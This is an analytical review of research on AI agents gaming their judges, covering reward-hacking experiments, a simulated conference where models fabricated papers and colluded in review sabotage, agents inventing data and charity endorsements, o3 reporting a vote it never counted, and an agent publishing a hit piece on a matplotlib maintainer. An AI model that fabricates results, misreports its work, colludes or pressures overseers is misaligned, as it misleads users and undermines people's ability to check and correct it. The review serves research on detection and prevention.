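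*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test of whether a model learns to solve a puzzle or cheat. The model has to combine some numbers to reach a target, but it can also edit the files that define the problem and check the answer. It gets the reward whenever the check passes. Of eight models, only two learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, while the other six got better at the puzzle. One of the two that cheated, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, changed the target to a number it could reach and ended up cheating about 60% of the time.

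The team then trained the models that had resisted on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which happened to cheat, before giving them the same reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now cheated 96% of the time, although Llama3.1-8B still hardly ever did. So a gameable reward wasn't enough by itself to make most of these small models cheat, but training on a few examples of cheating first made some of them very susceptible to such a reward.

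The idea that greater ability removes the incentive to cheat fits the models that started cheating when their honest performance stopped improving, but not those that gave up correct solutions they had already learned to find.

The habit spread to ordinary programming problems. On the HumanEval benchmark, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that relied on cheating rose from 3% to 38% after training. The models wrote the answers to the visible tests into their code instead of editing the checker, so they seem to have learned more than one way to cheat. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports transfer between less similar behaviors. Training a model to game code raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.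 This link between gaming tests and pleasing people is why the result matters for prestige goals.

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to peer review. They trained small models to answer science questions while another model scored the answers against a list of criteria (a rubric). Under one training method, the model first imitated answers by a larger model that could see the rubric, then was trained to raise its own score. By the end, 75.2% of its answers mentioned the rubric or vouched for their own quality. One answer, which was supposed to derive a result in statistical physics, got full marks after claiming to cover the full derivation and to be at least 7,000 words long. When the scoring model was told to give no credit for such claims, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

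Under the other recipe, the small model wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's choice of each next word. After the same training on scores, only 1.7% of its answers made such claims, and stricter judging barely lowered its average score, from 0.894 to 0.889. Training on a gameable score doesn't always produce a model that games it, and what the model learned beforehand can matter a great deal.

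El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, on whichever of their sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts a simulated audience preferred. They tracked five kinds of harmful content in each model, and nine of the ten rates went up. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's posts but fell in Llama's, even though Llama's posts also became more popular. Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often after training but won almost no extra customers, so the audience didn't always reward dishonesty. The gains carried over to people in the one setting tested, where participants preferred the trained Llama's sales text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

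None of these experiments shows whether a model aims for a high score or has merely learned habits that earn one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to distinguish the two by changing what a model believes. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents stating that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while the company's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it later needed to finish the job.

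The experiments used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so its conduct depended far less on what it thought would score well. Training a model to cheat also made it more responsive to what it believed the grader preferred. On a harmless choice of coding style, that belief shifted the behaviour of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points before such training and by 86 afterwards. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 points to 15.

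This is the best evidence that training can make a model aim for a high score, but it comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. A model that aims for a high score also doesn't always exploit flaws in the scoring. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied part of the same run and found that o3 reasoned more and more about how it was being graded. But successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training tasks, and they saw no sign of a malicious persona.

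### What might outweigh the gain

Human authors have later chances of recognition to protect. Suppose a researcher who is exposed would lose ten of them, each worth 1 with a 30% chance of success. Then *L* is 3, and in the starting case a detection rate of about 7% is enough to keep the researcher honest. An AI agent may have no later chances to lose, because its run ends when it submits the paper and the user's name is on it. Reputation restrains the agent only if it treats the user's loss as its own, or if its developer trains it to.

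Penalties during training can also reduce cheating. Khalifa and colleagues cut the reward for passing by cheating by 25% to 75%. Cheating fell below 20%, even though a model that couldn't solve the puzzle still gained by cheating. The largest penalty also reduced cheating on HumanEval, from 38% to 15%. Removing the cheating examples before training worked better, keeping cheating on the puzzle near zero and producing the highest honest performance of any condition.

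Trained honesty is the most direct objection to the whole argument. If dishonesty itself costs the agent *h* per unit of effort, gaming pays only when

*B*(*b* − *a*) > *dL* + *h*

With the starting numbers, an agent with an *h* of 0.2 or more wouldn't game its judges even if they could never catch it. But *h* has to apply whether or not anyone is checking. A model that is honest because it expects the grader to reward honesty has a large *dL*, not a large *h*, and will behave differently once it stops expecting that reward.

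Safety training changes behaviour. According to the OpenAI post, in a test that pushed the model to falsify a log, the late version of o3 misbehaved 95.2% of the time and the released version 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't know whether the released model acts honestly for the right reasons or has stopped putting its thoughts about grading into words. In another test, where a high score would have unwelcome consequences for the model, misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The 2025 talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes the same difficulty in related work with OpenAI, where training greatly reduced covert misbehaviour but the models could sometimes tell that they were being tested.

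The effect may also wear off with further training. A comment under another post, *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, quotes Schoen and Nitishinskaya as saying that models reasoned about reward more again when they got more capabilities training after safety training, though the researchers hadn't studied this in depth.

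## Cases in which agents misled or pressured their judges

The threshold in the last section implies that an agent that gives no weight to honesty will game its judges whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty for getting caught. Researchers can test this by offering a model the choice to cheat, or by giving it a task and seeing whether it cheats without being prompted. Agents have also misled and pressured people in public, outside any planned test.

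### Fabrication as a listed option

*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a game based on a machine-learning conference and played by language models. Fifty agents work in the same research area for ten rounds. Each is an author and a reviewer, so the papers it reviews compete with its own. In every round, an author has a budget and a few ideas. It can drop an idea, write an honest paper with more or less effort, or fabricate a result. Four reviewers score each paper, and the conference accepts the top 27%. Fabricated papers look stronger, but each reviewer has some chance of detecting one, and an author who gets caught can't submit for two rounds.

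The conferences were simulated, and nobody wrote actual papers. For each decision, the program sent the model the rules, the goal of getting its own papers accepted, the cost of every option and a forecast of how each version of a paper would score, and the model replied with its choice. The team ran 90 conferences with two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.7-Flash. Depending on the rules in force, author agents running on DeepSeek fabricated between 0.2% and 0.7% of their papers, while those running on Qwen fabricated between 51.3% and 56.1%.

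Fabrication was usually a bad move in this game. Li and colleagues also ran the conference with simple programs that chose whichever action was expected to bring the most acceptances. Those programs fabricated only 3.3% of their papers, and the reviewers caught 75% of the fakes. Four independent reviewers would catch that share if each had a 29% chance of spotting a fake (1 − 0.71⁴ ≈ 0.75). So the Qwen author agents probably weren't weighing the risk very well. They also asked for more than their budget or submission limit allowed in 50–55% of their decisions, although the model had answered about eight of nine quiz questions on the rules correctly.

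DeepSeek's low rate is hard to interpret too. Its author agents may have been unwilling to fabricate, or they may have worked out that fabrication didn't benefit them. They did respond to other incentives. In conferences without sabotage, they submitted nothing in 28–30% of decisions when an author's future submission limit depended on its average past score, compared with 13% under a fixed limit. Running the game again with no chance of detection would help distinguish the two explanations.

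### Sabotage by members of a ring

Depending on the conference, reviewers could also score a rival's paper two levels too low (for example, 3 instead of 6), give an ally's paper the top score, or do both. The allies belonged to two rings of five agents. The conferences audited 1% of dishonest reviews and gave the reviewers they caught a two-round suspension.

A lone reviewer gains very little from sabotage. The reviewer can push one paper out but can't choose which rejected paper replaces it. If 30 papers might replace it and one of them is the reviewer's own, the reviewer gains a 1 in 30 chance of an acceptance. In a ring of five where each member has one paper among the 30, a member who counts its allies' acceptances as its own gains a 5 in 30 chance for the same risk of an audit.

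The table shows how often reviewers chose sabotage when they had the chance, in conferences with a fixed submission limit where both kinds of dishonesty were possible.

| Reviewers | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the rings | 12% | 13% |
| Ring members told to count their allies' acceptances | 75% | 30% |
| Ring members told to count only their own | 39% | 26% |

The last row is surprising because these ring members had no more to gain from sabotage than anyone else, but they chose it far more often than the outsiders in the same conferences (12% for DeepSeek and 15% for Qwen). The simple programs showed no such effect under the same instructions. Li and colleagues link the result to earlier evidence that language models favour their own group.

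DeepSeek almost never fabricated as an author, yet it took three-quarters of its chances to sabotage as a member of a ring. The difference in risk may partly explain this, since reviewers caught most fabrications but the conference audited hardly any reviews. The sabotage hurt rivals more clearly than it hurt the conference. In DeepSeek's conferences with a fixed limit, the accepted papers were worth 8.4% more in total when the rules allowed sabotage and no rings existed. Authors also skipped fewer rounds in those conferences, which may explain the higher total.

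### What a menu can show

The prompt in this experiment named fabrication as an option, gave its price and the odds of detection, and described the whole situation as a game. An agent writing a real paper has to think of fabrication by itself. Bluffing is also legitimate in many games, and a model may well treat fabrication as the same kind of move. The fabrication rates therefore show how these two models choose from a list of moves, but they are weak evidence of how often either model would invent results when nobody had suggested it.

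The results on rings are more reliable because members and outsiders faced the same kind of choice under the same audit. Even if the framing inflated every rate, it doesn't easily explain why the rates for members and outsiders differed.

A menu can also make agents look better behaved than they are, because it contains only the tactics its designers thought of. Li and colleagues did not give their author agents the option of publicly attacking a reviewer.

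### Told to be faithful, trained to be liked

El and Zou offered their models no dishonest options and instructed them in the prompts to stay faithful to the facts. Training the models on simulated audiences, described in the last section, still made most kinds of harmful content more common.

The model based each message on a real Amazon product description, political candidate's biography or news article. It wrote two versions, and 20 characters played by GPT-4o mini commented on both and each chose one. One training method had the model imitate the version that most characters preferred. The other also had it predict their comments. El and Zou used 1,024 sources of each type for training and a different 1,024 for testing, and they had GPT-4o check the new messages for each type of harm.

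The examples involve small details. Before training, one model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the case's material. After one kind of training, the pitch promised "high-quality materials", and after the other it specified soft silicone, which isn't in the product description. In another example, a news article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and a trained model's post put the number at 80. The audience read the messages without the sources, so it couldn't reward accuracy. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and might punish invented details.

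The most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen's social media posts, and fewer than one in twenty of those posts contained any disinformation even after training. For Llama, misrepresentation in sales pitches went from 2.3% to at most 2.6%. The test for disinformation is also crude. It checks whether a message contains a number that the source doesn't, so it would flag a true figure from elsewhere and miss a false claim without numbers.

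El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of short biographies. Populist language and misleading sales pitches increased again, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Together, the two experiments are fairly good evidence that models can break an instruction to be truthful when training rewards only popularity. The kinds of falsehood a model learns seem to depend on its audience.

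### When the task can't be done honestly

In *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026), the agents are language models that can run code and write files, and their task is to write a scientific report. Each of the 33 scenarios contains a hidden obstacle, such as a data file with column headings but no data, so the only honest outcome is to stop and explain why the report can't be written. The agents can still finish the report, and nothing in the task mentions fabrication. They have nobody to win over and were not trained on an audience's preferences.

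Yang and colleagues ran seven models once on each scenario and judged 36 of the 231 runs (15.6%) to be misconduct. That rate excludes another 43 runs they labelled "flawed", meaning that the work was unsound but not dishonest. Including them raises it to 34.2%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet failed once, GPT 5.2 twice and Kimi 2.5 Pro twelve times.

Claude's one failure involved an empty file of sensor readings. It reported loading 2,400 rows, described four machines that don't exist, calculated their vibration and temperature, and drew up a maintenance schedule. In another scenario, Kimi had to turn an incomplete laboratory notebook into a procedure for making copper nanoparticles. It filled the gaps with specific settings, including a centrifuge speed of 4,000 revolutions per minute, and attributed them to the literature, even though following such a procedure could injure someone.

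The agents rarely used tricks to raise their scores. No model tuned its method on the test data or reported only its favourable metrics, although the benchmark includes scenarios where both would be tempting. Most problems arose when something the agent needed was missing. When a task required a particular outside service that the agent couldn't access, most models invented the service's reply. These agents seem to have been trying to fill a gap, unlike the agents Epoch AI observed, which reran their training to get a luckier score.

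The standing prompt made things worse by telling agents not to stop, ask for clarification or report failure, so agents had to disobey it to answer honestly. Yang and colleagues removed those instructions and reran the missing-data scenarios three times in each condition.

| Outcome (63 runs per condition) | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent finished the report with made-up data | 36 (57.1%) | 35 (55.6%) |
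| Agent made up data and didn't say so | 13 (20.6%) | 2 (3.2%) |

The pressure had little effect on whether agents made up data and mainly affected whether they admitted it. This matters to anyone building a scaffold, because a loop that restarts an agent every time it stops may apply similar pressure. An admission also doesn't correct the rest of the report, and Yang and colleagues found that agents often listed their limitations in one section but left the unsupported conclusions in the others.

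The numbers are rough because there are only three scenarios of each type, and the team labelled the runs itself without measuring how well its annotators agreed. When the team tried using language models to label the runs, the models were right less than 85% of the time, even with a checklist for each scenario and the full record of the run, and the task is harder for an automated reviewer that sees only the finished paper.

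### How a refusal became an endorsement

The agents in the AI Village, which pursue open-ended goals in public, spent part of October 2025 trying to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks which benefits a person might qualify for. The judges were the charities that the village's Claude agents wrote to in order to promote the tool. According to Tekofsky, only Heifer International answered. Two of its representatives replied separately, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both said no.

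Opus 4.1 understood the reply from Heifer, a charity. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had declined the tool but had "engaged with our outreach", and concluded that it must have reviewed the tool. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had turned the tool down but had also validated it, and called this "social proof".

The claim grew as the agents reused it. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable. It told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how fast the pages loaded, though the agent o3 had done that. Later it credited the testing to a senior director. Claude Haiku 4.5 announced that Heifer had fully adopted the tool and that one or two more charities were joining. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added that Heifer had pointed out its potential for addiction recovery programmes. Even Opus 4.1, which had its own refusal on file, eventually described the tool as "Heifer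 International validated and deploying globally".

Other charities would reasonably take a respected charity's endorsement into account, so inventing one is gaming by the definition used here, whatever the agents intended. Their intent is hard to establish, because Opus 4.1's notes contained both the refusal and the claim about social proof. Tekofsky's best guess is a kind of doublethink, with the model holding two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

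The agents may also have been copying their own earlier behavior. When the same Claude agents later promoted their puzzle game, most began with accurate emails and started making things up after five or ten. This resembles the drift experiments, in which models continued whatever pattern was already in the record. If each email is slightly bolder than the last, an agent can end up making false claims without ever deciding to lie.

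Copying can't explain all of the false claims. Sonnet 4.5 opened its campaign for the game by telling the host of a gaming channel that it had followed the channel "for years", when the village was seven months old. Sonnet 3.7 decided what kind of evidence would impress its reader, then made up testimonials from teachers and player counts. Its reasoning at that point mentioned "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance".

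At the time, Tekofsky had found no case in which an agent wrote that it intended to lie and then did so. AI Digest later went through 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64, about one in 1,700, in which an agent said it intended to fabricate something. But most of the roughly 300 emails the agents tried to send contained false claims without any such statement, so counting stated intentions will miss most of the falsehoods that reach people.

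Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven emails, all of them truthful. That is a small sample, and several Claude agents also started well and went wrong only after five to ten emails. GPT-5 also sent only seven, though, and they included invented endorsements. Gemini's record elsewhere in the village is mixed, as it often blamed its own mistakes on software bugs and gave up.

Very few people read any of this, since most of the emails never arrived.

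Earlier in 2025, o3 had put itself in charge of organising an event, and viewers of the village encouraged a public vote on whether it should keep the role. When they asked for the result, o3 reported one in its own favour without looking at the votes. Sonnet 3.7 counted them and found nine of the thirteen against o3, which then gave up the position. Tekofsky suspects that o3 often invents placeholder data, then treats the data as real after condensing its notes.

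### An attack on a maintainer

The village's agents flattered their judges' likely preferences. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun went after the judge instead.

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. Volunteers maintain it and decide which changes to accept. One of them, Shambaugh, tells the story in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts. Coding agents had been sending the project so much poor work that it now required a human who understood the change to take responsibility for any new code.

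The agent MJ Rathbun ran in OpenClaw, the same scaffold that Kirgis and colleagues used. According to the agent's website, its mission was to "bootstrap my existence by creating value through code". Taken literally, this goal is about merit, but code doesn't help a project until a maintainer accepts it, so in practice the agent depended on maintainers' approval.

The agent found an open issue that suggested replacing one function with a faster equivalent. It identified three places where the swap was safe, measured a 36% drop in running time (from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds), and submitted the change. The issue was labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). The maintainer closed the request and explained that the issue was for human contributors.

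The agent described what it did next in a post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026). It searched the maintainer's past contributions, found that the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from him, and called this hypocrisy. Under the heading "Counterattack", it says that it then wrote a "scathing" blog post, published it, and linked to it from the closed request. The scathing post accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and Shambaugh says that it also presented invented details as fact. The agent's planned next steps included watching for his response, perhaps appealing to the other maintainers, and collecting more incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights".

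Every item in that plan is concrete and checkable, but none of them improves the code. The agent could have looked for an issue that was open to it, or asked its operator to vouch for the change. Part of what it wrote was a legitimate argument, since a project could choose to judge code by quality alone. Brennan and Pettit would call that argument "framing", an attempt to influence which qualities count. But speculating in public about a volunteer's insecurities penalizes the volunteer for saying no and provides no information about the code.

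The code wasn't as good as the agent claimed, either. In a second post, Shambaugh explains that he found the speed-up himself and spent longer describing it than he would have needed to make the change, so that a newcomer could learn from doing it. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have accepted the change from anyone.

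The attack didn't get the change accepted, but it persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. The agent then apologised in the discussion of the request and in a new post. It left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

### Who decided on the attack?

The agent's operator came forward anonymously several days later and described the project as a social experiment. Some of the story is documented in public records, and some comes only from the operator.

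| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The account submitted the code, attacked the maintainer and apologised | Public posts and GitHub records |
| Software was running the account at the time | 59 hours of continuous activity, day and night |
| The operator told the agent to find bugs, fix them and blog often | The operator's word, which fits the agent's earlier activity |
| The operator neither ordered the attack nor read it first | The operator's word, and a confused comment by the agent |
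| A short personality file shaped the agent's behaviour | A text from the operator, which largely matches one on the agent's blog |

Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's 59 hours of activity from GitHub data and found that the attack came eight hours in. A person couldn't have kept up that schedule, but could have sent the agent an instruction without it appearing in the log. The agent wrote that its operator gave it guidance only after the incident, but the same comment suggested that the agent had deployed itself, so the comment is weak evidence.

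The operator said they supervised the agent with messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, the operator told the agent to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* reports an apology to Shambaugh and notes that nobody has explained why the agent kept running for six more days.

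The personality file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God". It instructs the agent to have strong opinions, to push back, and not to stand down when it is right, but also not to be obnoxious or leak private information. If the file is genuine, nobody had to order an attack, because the agent had instructions to be combative, a blog to publish on and no one reviewing its posts. The operator says they don't know when the line about standing down appeared. OpenClaw agents can edit their own personality files, so the agent may have added that line itself.

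In his fourth post, Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, the chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and the chance that a human was posing as an AI at 5%. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* also left open the last possibility, calling the agent "alleged" and noting that people had often posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. But the speed of the work and the style of the posts make a human author unlikely. The public evidence is much weaker on whether the operator ordered the attack, and Shambaugh's odds depend largely on believing the anonymous operator, who has a good reason to play down their part.

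### Checking, obstacles and approval

The cases differ in how well anyone could check the agent's claims, whether something blocked honest progress, and whether success meant winning approval.

| Case | Could anyone check? | Was honest progress blocked? | Did success mean approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in the conference game | Yes, reviewers could catch most fabrication | No | Yes |
| Ring members in the conference game | Hardly, with audits of 1% | No | Yes |
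| Models trained on an audience | No, the audience saw no sources | No | Yes |
| Reports with missing data | Only from the files, after the run | Yes | No, it meant a finished report |
| Outreach emails | Only by asking the charity | Yes, nobody accepted the tool | Yes |
| Matplotlib | The code, yes; the accusations, not easily | Yes | Yes |

This kind of behaviour can occur without a prestige goal. The agents in SciIntegrity-Bench invented data even though they had no judge to impress. The behaviour can also occur when an honest path is open, as with the audience-trained models, which could have written honest messages at any time.

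Checking was weak in nearly every case in the table. In the six-day research experiment, by contrast, reviewers kept finding fault with the agents' drafts, and the team found no significant reward hacking, even though the agents had failing projects and wanted a good grade. This one contrast is limited evidence that checking made the difference, because the table includes only cases where something went wrong, and nobody has counted the agents that went unchecked and behaved well.

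Two of the cases also show where better checking might not help. The Qwen agents writing papers fabricated half of them even though their prompt included the odds of detection, and a penalty can't deter an agent that doesn't take it into account. Matplotlib's maintainers reviewed code carefully and had a clear policy on who could submit it. The agent responded by publishing on its own blog, where it didn't need anyone's approval.

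## How recognition can be kept tied to merit

An agent that misleads its reviewers usually spoils one decision. When thousands of authors compete for the same recognition, they can also change how carefully reviewers read, and careless reviewing then changes which kind of research is rewarded. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model this feedback in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when people copy the ones that succeed.

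### A game between authors and reviewers

Each author in the model chooses between acceptance-oriented and exploratory work. Acceptance-oriented authors pick projects for their chances with reviewers, though the resulting papers can still be sound. Exploratory authors accept less certain recognition for the sake of a discovery. Each reviewer chooses between a careful assessment, checking the claims that matter, and a quick one, relying on easily spotted signs of merit such as polish, a familiar structure or an AI reviewer's score. Both people and AI systems can follow any of these strategies.

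For an author, the difference in payoff between the two kinds of work is

advantage of acceptance-oriented work = *α* + *βy*

Here *y* is the share of reviews that are quick, *α* is the advantage when every review is careful, and *β* is how much the advantage would grow if every review became quick.

Suppose an acceptance is worth 1 to an author, and acceptance-oriented papers cost 0.1 less to produce. Careful reviewers accept them 20 percentage points less often than exploratory papers, and quick reviewers accept them 30 points more often. Then *α* is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 and *β* is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The two kinds of work pay equally when

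*y*\* = −*α*/*β*

which is 20% here. Above that, acceptance-oriented work pays better, even if almost four in five reviews are still careful. If AI tools then make acceptance-oriented work cheaper by another 0.05, *α* rises to −0.05 and the threshold falls to 10%, although no reviewer has become any less careful.

Reviewers face a similar choice. A quick review saves time, and it saves more when acceptance-oriented authors submit more papers or papers that take longer to check. In Liu and colleagues' example, reviewers do better by reviewing quickly once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented work.

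With numbers like these, the community has two stable outcomes: either all authors explore and all reviewers take care, or all authors aim for acceptance and all reviews are quick. Nobody in either gains by switching alone, so a community can get stuck in the second even if everyone would prefer the first. Which outcome it reaches depends on where it starts and, when only one of the two thresholds has been passed, on whether authors or reviewers adjust faster.

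Publication counts may not show whether a community's researchers are exploring or aiming for acceptance. In Liu and colleagues' example, reviewers accept 65% of papers in either case. If an accepted paper written to get accepted is worth 0.6 times as much as an exploratory one, the accepted work is worth 40% less when everyone aims for acceptance. If it is worth 1.2 times as much, the accepted work is worth 20% more. The incentives alone therefore can't show that aiming for acceptance harms science.

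Liu and colleagues present the model as a warning, not a forecast. Its numbers are illustrative, and researchers have yet to measure *α* and *β* at a real conference. The feedback would disappear if AI tools made careful checking so easy that extra papers no longer pushed reviewers towards quick assessments.

Even the share of quick reviews is hard to find out. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned reviewers to a ban on language models or to a policy allowing limited help. The policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. In a later survey, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted a use that it forbade. A conference therefore can't infer from its rules how its reviewers work. Nor does using a model show that a review was quick, since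 a reviewer may use one only to tidy up a careful review.

### Audits of logs and code

The conference could pay for careful assessments of a random share of papers. In the model, a large enough share makes exploratory work the better strategy, even if every other review is quick. The share needed is 1 + *α*/*β*, or 80% with the numbers above, which would be very expensive.

The share is so high because an audited author loses only the benefit of a quick review. The detection threshold for gaming implies that a conference could audit far fewer papers if it also punished authors. But punishing authors for sound papers on fashionable topics would be unfair, because writing them isn't misconduct. Audits are therefore better suited to finding hidden flaws than to making authors more adventurous.

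Whether an auditor catches hidden flaws depends heavily on what the auditor can see. In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) gave two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and Sakana's AI Scientist-v2, a newly invented problem that couldn't have been in the models' training data. The systems had to work out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. Both often replaced the data they were given with a smaller dataset or one they had made themselves, and didn't mention this in the papers they wrote.

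Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for five kinds of flaw, such as an undisclosed change of data, in a set of cases that were half flawed and half sound. The model was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the paper, barely better than chance, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the logs and code. If a system runs many experiments and reports only the luckiest result, the paper may not mention the others, but the logs can show them.

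The auditor's job was easier than it would be at a conference, because it had instructions for detecting each kind of flaw and the team had planted some of the flaws. Flaws would also be rarer among real submissions than in a balanced set. If one paper in ten had a flaw, and the auditor was right 81.5% of the time about flawed and sound papers alike, about two-thirds of its warnings would be false. Somebody would have to check every warning. Storage also costs money, and some companies won't want to reveal how their systems work.

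An audit also depends on an accurate log. An agent willing to mislead reviewers could also mislead the auditor by editing the log, so the scaffold should record it somewhere the agent can't write. Authors may also conceal that they used an agent. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to include a section on how the authors used AI, but the conference largely has to trust what they report.

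Some problems are visible without any logs. For *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, Shah (2026) searched for papers whose own text shows that they have no real results, and lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027. One has the note "All values are simulated placeholder results" under its tables, and others have "TBD" or blanks in place of missing content. Shah cautions that these statements don't show whether AI wrote the papers or whether anyone meant to deceive. An automated search takes very little effort, but it catches only authors who didn't read their own paper, and they can easily delete such statements next time.

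Interviewing authors is slower and harder to evade. An editor of the journal TMLR invited authors to discuss ten submissions that were heading for rejection without review, and most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their own work. The editor had picked papers that already looked bad, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is. Interviews also test only understanding, and authors who understand their paper perfectly well might still have left out two datasets.

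### Paying for careful reviews

A conference can also reward careful reviewing. In the model, if the reward is large enough, reviewers take care however many papers they face, and authors return to exploratory work. The reward may only need to be temporary. Once enough authors and reviewers have switched, each group gives the other a reason to continue, but if the reward ends too early, both return to their earlier behavior.

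It is hard to decide which reviews deserve recognition. Slides from NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025) describe a randomised trial in which researchers rated either an original review or a version padded with useless text, such as a copy of the paper's abstract. The padded reviews scored 4.29 on a seven-point scale and the originals 3.73. Authors aren't neutral judges either, because they rate favourable reviews more highly. A bonus based on such ratings would reward long, favourable reviews, which a language model can write in seconds.

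It might be better to reward reviewers for finding errors planted in papers, since padding their reviews wouldn't help them do that. The same slides describe an experiment at a leading AI conference in which Shah and the conference's chairs put a major error into each of three versions of a paper and collected 79 reviews to see who noticed. Nobody seems to have tried rewarding reviewers for finding such errors. Reviewers would have to spend time on papers that nobody needs judged, and they might pay less attention to whether a paper matters if they were rewarded only for finding mistakes.

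There is better evidence for helping reviewers than for paying them. In a trial at ICLR 2025 covering about 20,000 reviews, randomly chosen reviewers received private AI feedback on vague or mistaken comments. According to the NeurIPS slides, 27% of them revised their review, about 17 percentage points more than among reviewers who got no feedback. Human evaluators preferred the revised reviews. But the feedback didn't significantly change acceptance rates, and the trial didn't measure whether the conference chose better papers.

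Conferences mostly rely on penalties. ICLR (2026) said it would remove reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flag for poor reviews, and ICML may reject all the papers of a reviewer who fails in their duties. Such rules probably deter reviewers from skipping a review or writing two careless lines, but give them little reason to spend an afternoon checking a proof.

### Judging the plan before the result

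For a registered report, reviewers decide whether to accept a study based on its question and plan, before the results are known. Once they accept it, the journal commits to publishing the study if the researchers follow the plan faithfully, whatever they find. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013.

A registered report would remove the temptation in the example of the training method that works on three datasets and fails on two. The reviewers would have approved a test on all five, so leaving out the failures would break the agreement without improving the paper's chances. Researchers would also have little reason to repeat a run until they got a lucky result. In the model, a registered report reduces *β*, because an impressive result no longer gives a paper an advantage with quick reviewers.

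An agent could still game the plan. Experiments that take a human team months may take an agent a night, so it could run them in secret, keep the idea that worked, and then submit a plan for it as if the experiments hadn't been run. Reviewers may also prefer plans that sound ambitious. Much good research changes direction halfway through, which makes the format a poor fit for theory and open-ended exploration. Liu and colleagues propose a version for AI research in which agents would compare the finished paper with the plan, but they didn't simulate it and offer no evidence that it would help.

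NeurIPS took a smaller step in 2026, according to the news report *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026). It asked authors to choose a type of contribution and reviewers to judge novelty by the standards of that type, so that a negative result could count as a contribution. NeurIPS still accepts or rejects papers after the results are known, so authors still have a reason to make those results look good.

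### Limits on submissions

Careful reviewing alone may not be enough if authors can produce acceptance-oriented papers much faster than exploratory ones. In one version of Liu and colleagues' example, an author can write two acceptance-oriented papers in the time it takes to write one exploratory paper. Even when all reviewers are careful, the two papers have a net value to the author of 2 × (0.45 − 0.10) = 0.70, compared with 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 for the exploratory paper. Careful reviewing and exploratory work are then no longer a stable outcome. A limit on submissions removes this advantage, at least for authors who reach the limit.

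The limits differ a good deal between conferences. The table compares the limits at ICLR 2027 and AISTATS 2027, a conference on AI and statistics. The last column assumes that decisions are independent and that each paper has a 14.9% chance of acceptance, the rate at which one NeurIPS committee accepted papers that the other rejected.

| Author | Limit | Chance that at least one such paper gets in |
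|---|---|---|
| Established, ICLR | 20 | 96% |
| Established, AISTATS | 12 | 86% |
| New, AISTATS | 3 | 38% |
| New, ICLR, with no established co-author | 1 | 15% |

Only the limits for new authors do much to stop someone from relying on luck. ICLR's chairs admit that their limit of 20 papers per author is far higher than they consider reasonable. They kept it high because junior researchers can't always control which papers the head of their group joins. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded 20 papers the year before.

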